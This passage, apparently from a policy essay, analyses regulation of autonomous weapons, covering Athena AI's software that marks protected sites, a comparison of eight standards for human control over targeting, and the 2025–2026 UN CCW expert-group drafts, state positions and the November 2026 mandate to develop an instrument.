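The Australian company Athena AI makes software that uses recognition to help people make targeting decisions. It marks hospitals and other things the law protects, as well as people who may be civilians or surrendering. The person using it still chooses the target and is responsible for the attack.

This changes the consequences of a mistake. If the software wrongly marks a barracks as a hospital, the attacker loses time or a target. If it misses a hospital, the building is at least no worse marked than before. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 buildings, 50 are protected. The software marks 45 of those and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others, leaving about 907 unmarked buildings, 5 of them protected. Before anyone else checks, the chance that an unmarked building is protected is about 1 in 180, down from 1 in 20 before the software was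 used.

The gain disappears if officers start to treat a missing mark as permission, and they are more likely to do so when the aid is usually right. The five missed hospitals would then be in more danger than if the army had never bought the software. An interface could reduce the risk by displaying "not checked" or "no protected sign found" and never "clear". Even so, this use of recognition is much less demanding for the machine than selecting targets, and armies can adopt it without settling most of the disputes about autonomy.

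### Eight sets of answers

| Standard | Who defines the target class | Error tolerated | Last required human check | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a soldier | Left open | No more risk to civilians than from competent soldiers | May be before launch | Maker, commander or regulator, and sometimes nobody |
| US directive | Designers and commanders | No figure | May be at activation | Those who authorise, direct or operate |
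| Target-profile rules | People, but never with people as the class | No figure | Launch, for a limited place and time | The user |
| Two bans plus limits | Treaty limits it to objects military by nature | No figure, but effects must be predictable | Launch, with a means to cancel | Users and commanders |
| Five levels | A person, unless states agree otherwise | No figure | Just before the attack, by default | The person in control |
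| Tracking and tracing | Whoever's reasons the system tracks | No figure | Left open | At least one informed person |
| Advance control directive | The commander who signs | Whatever the directive says | The signature | Those who sign |
| Marking protected things | The attacker, who also sees the marks | No figure | Just before the attack | The attacker |

None of the eight standards gives a number for error. This is defensible, because the share of a recogniser's reports that are correct depends so much on where it is used. A rule could still require the commander to write down, before each mission, how many civilian objects she expects the weapon to attack. She would need the false alarm rate from tests in similar places and an estimate of the civilian traffic. If she had neither, that would be important in deciding whether to launch.

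### The Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

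The group's mandate from 2023, which CCW (2025) reproduces, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts worked on a draft that the chair kept revising. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Article 36 (2025) had objected that "integrated combination" might cover only a single physical unit, although a system's functions may be spread out. The word "functionally" seems to meet that objection. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so a government can't escape the definition by saying that a person "selected" all the tanks in a valley.

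The draft's prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. They cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The more practical part concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
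- users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- the system can't significantly change the parameters of its mission by itself, for example by learning during use
- users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables or destroys itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

The ICRC cites the last of these as an earlier form of the restriction it wants, but "military objects" is vaguer than "military objectives by nature" and might include the bus full of soldiers. Under the draft, states should also test weapons in realistic simulations, reduce automation bias and investigate incidents. The draft rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. Of the four questions, it deals best with who is accountable. It requires a person to make a legal assessment but doesn't specify how close to the attack this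 must happen, and it gives no figure for error.

### What the states cut

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they had removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final report also covers only the law of war, whereas the earlier draft referred to international law in general. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on weakening the text.

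The day before, the chair had explained some of his changes, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria's delegate regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities into one that these can be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. That is true, but the rule is needed precisely for operators who could have understood the recogniser and didn't.

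The wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to a UN transcript. In another UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Neither version includes "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

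Judged by the test results, the most serious losses were predictability and reliability, because a recogniser that does well in familiar places may fail in new ones. Losing design and development also matters, because people choose labels and often thresholds at those stages. These losses are only partial. Human Rights Watch says the report still restricts systems that can't comply with the law of war and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. The chair, introducing the report a week later in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said it requires users to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

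### Reasons for and against a binding rule

Supporters of a treaty argue mainly that it is urgent and would make the rules clearer. Austria told the September meeting that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, worries about accountability, and warns that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

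Russia told the same meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important but said each state should decide what form it takes. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. Türkiye opposed treating the experts' work as even a step towards a binding instrument. China was more guarded and supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept.

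Existing law does prohibit attacks on civilians, whatever guides the weapon, but the claim that it is enough is a weak argument against a new rule. Sari and the ICRC read the same article on verification and disagree about whether a machine may do the verifying, and an officer preparing a launch can't wait for scholars to settle the question. Russia's argument about reduced harm may be true of some weapons, but it supports rules that permit those weapons and require evidence about the others. If each state decides for itself what control means, any state can declare 20 seconds sufficient.

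Britain's position is closer to the American one than its language suggests. Its policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be real-time supervision or setting the system's parameters beforehand. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee pressed the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout the weapons' life, but the government declined to adopt a definition.

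The main argument for relaxing the human choice of targets is that adversaries won't care about a human in the loop, as the British official told Semafor. This argument is strong for defence against fast weapons, where a crew that waits may die. It is weak for a search for vehicles in a town, because the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers doesn't lapse when the enemy ignores it, and the human check isn't there to prevent slower enemy attacks on one's own side. Those who want to relax the rule also need to say which kind of target they mean, since British policy already allows control through parameters set in advance.

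### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

Before the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Support had grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count, though backing a binding instrument is not quite the same commitment as backing negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

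Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, possibly as a new protocol to the convention. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to the conference president in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

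The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is for an instrument, while the old one was only for elements of one. But the governments that cut predictability from the text in September will take part in the talks over the next two years, and each of them can still refuse the result.

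Supporters could instead seek a treaty outside the convention, which would not need Russia's or America's consent. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only a weak protocol. More than 160 states joined the resulting 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it.
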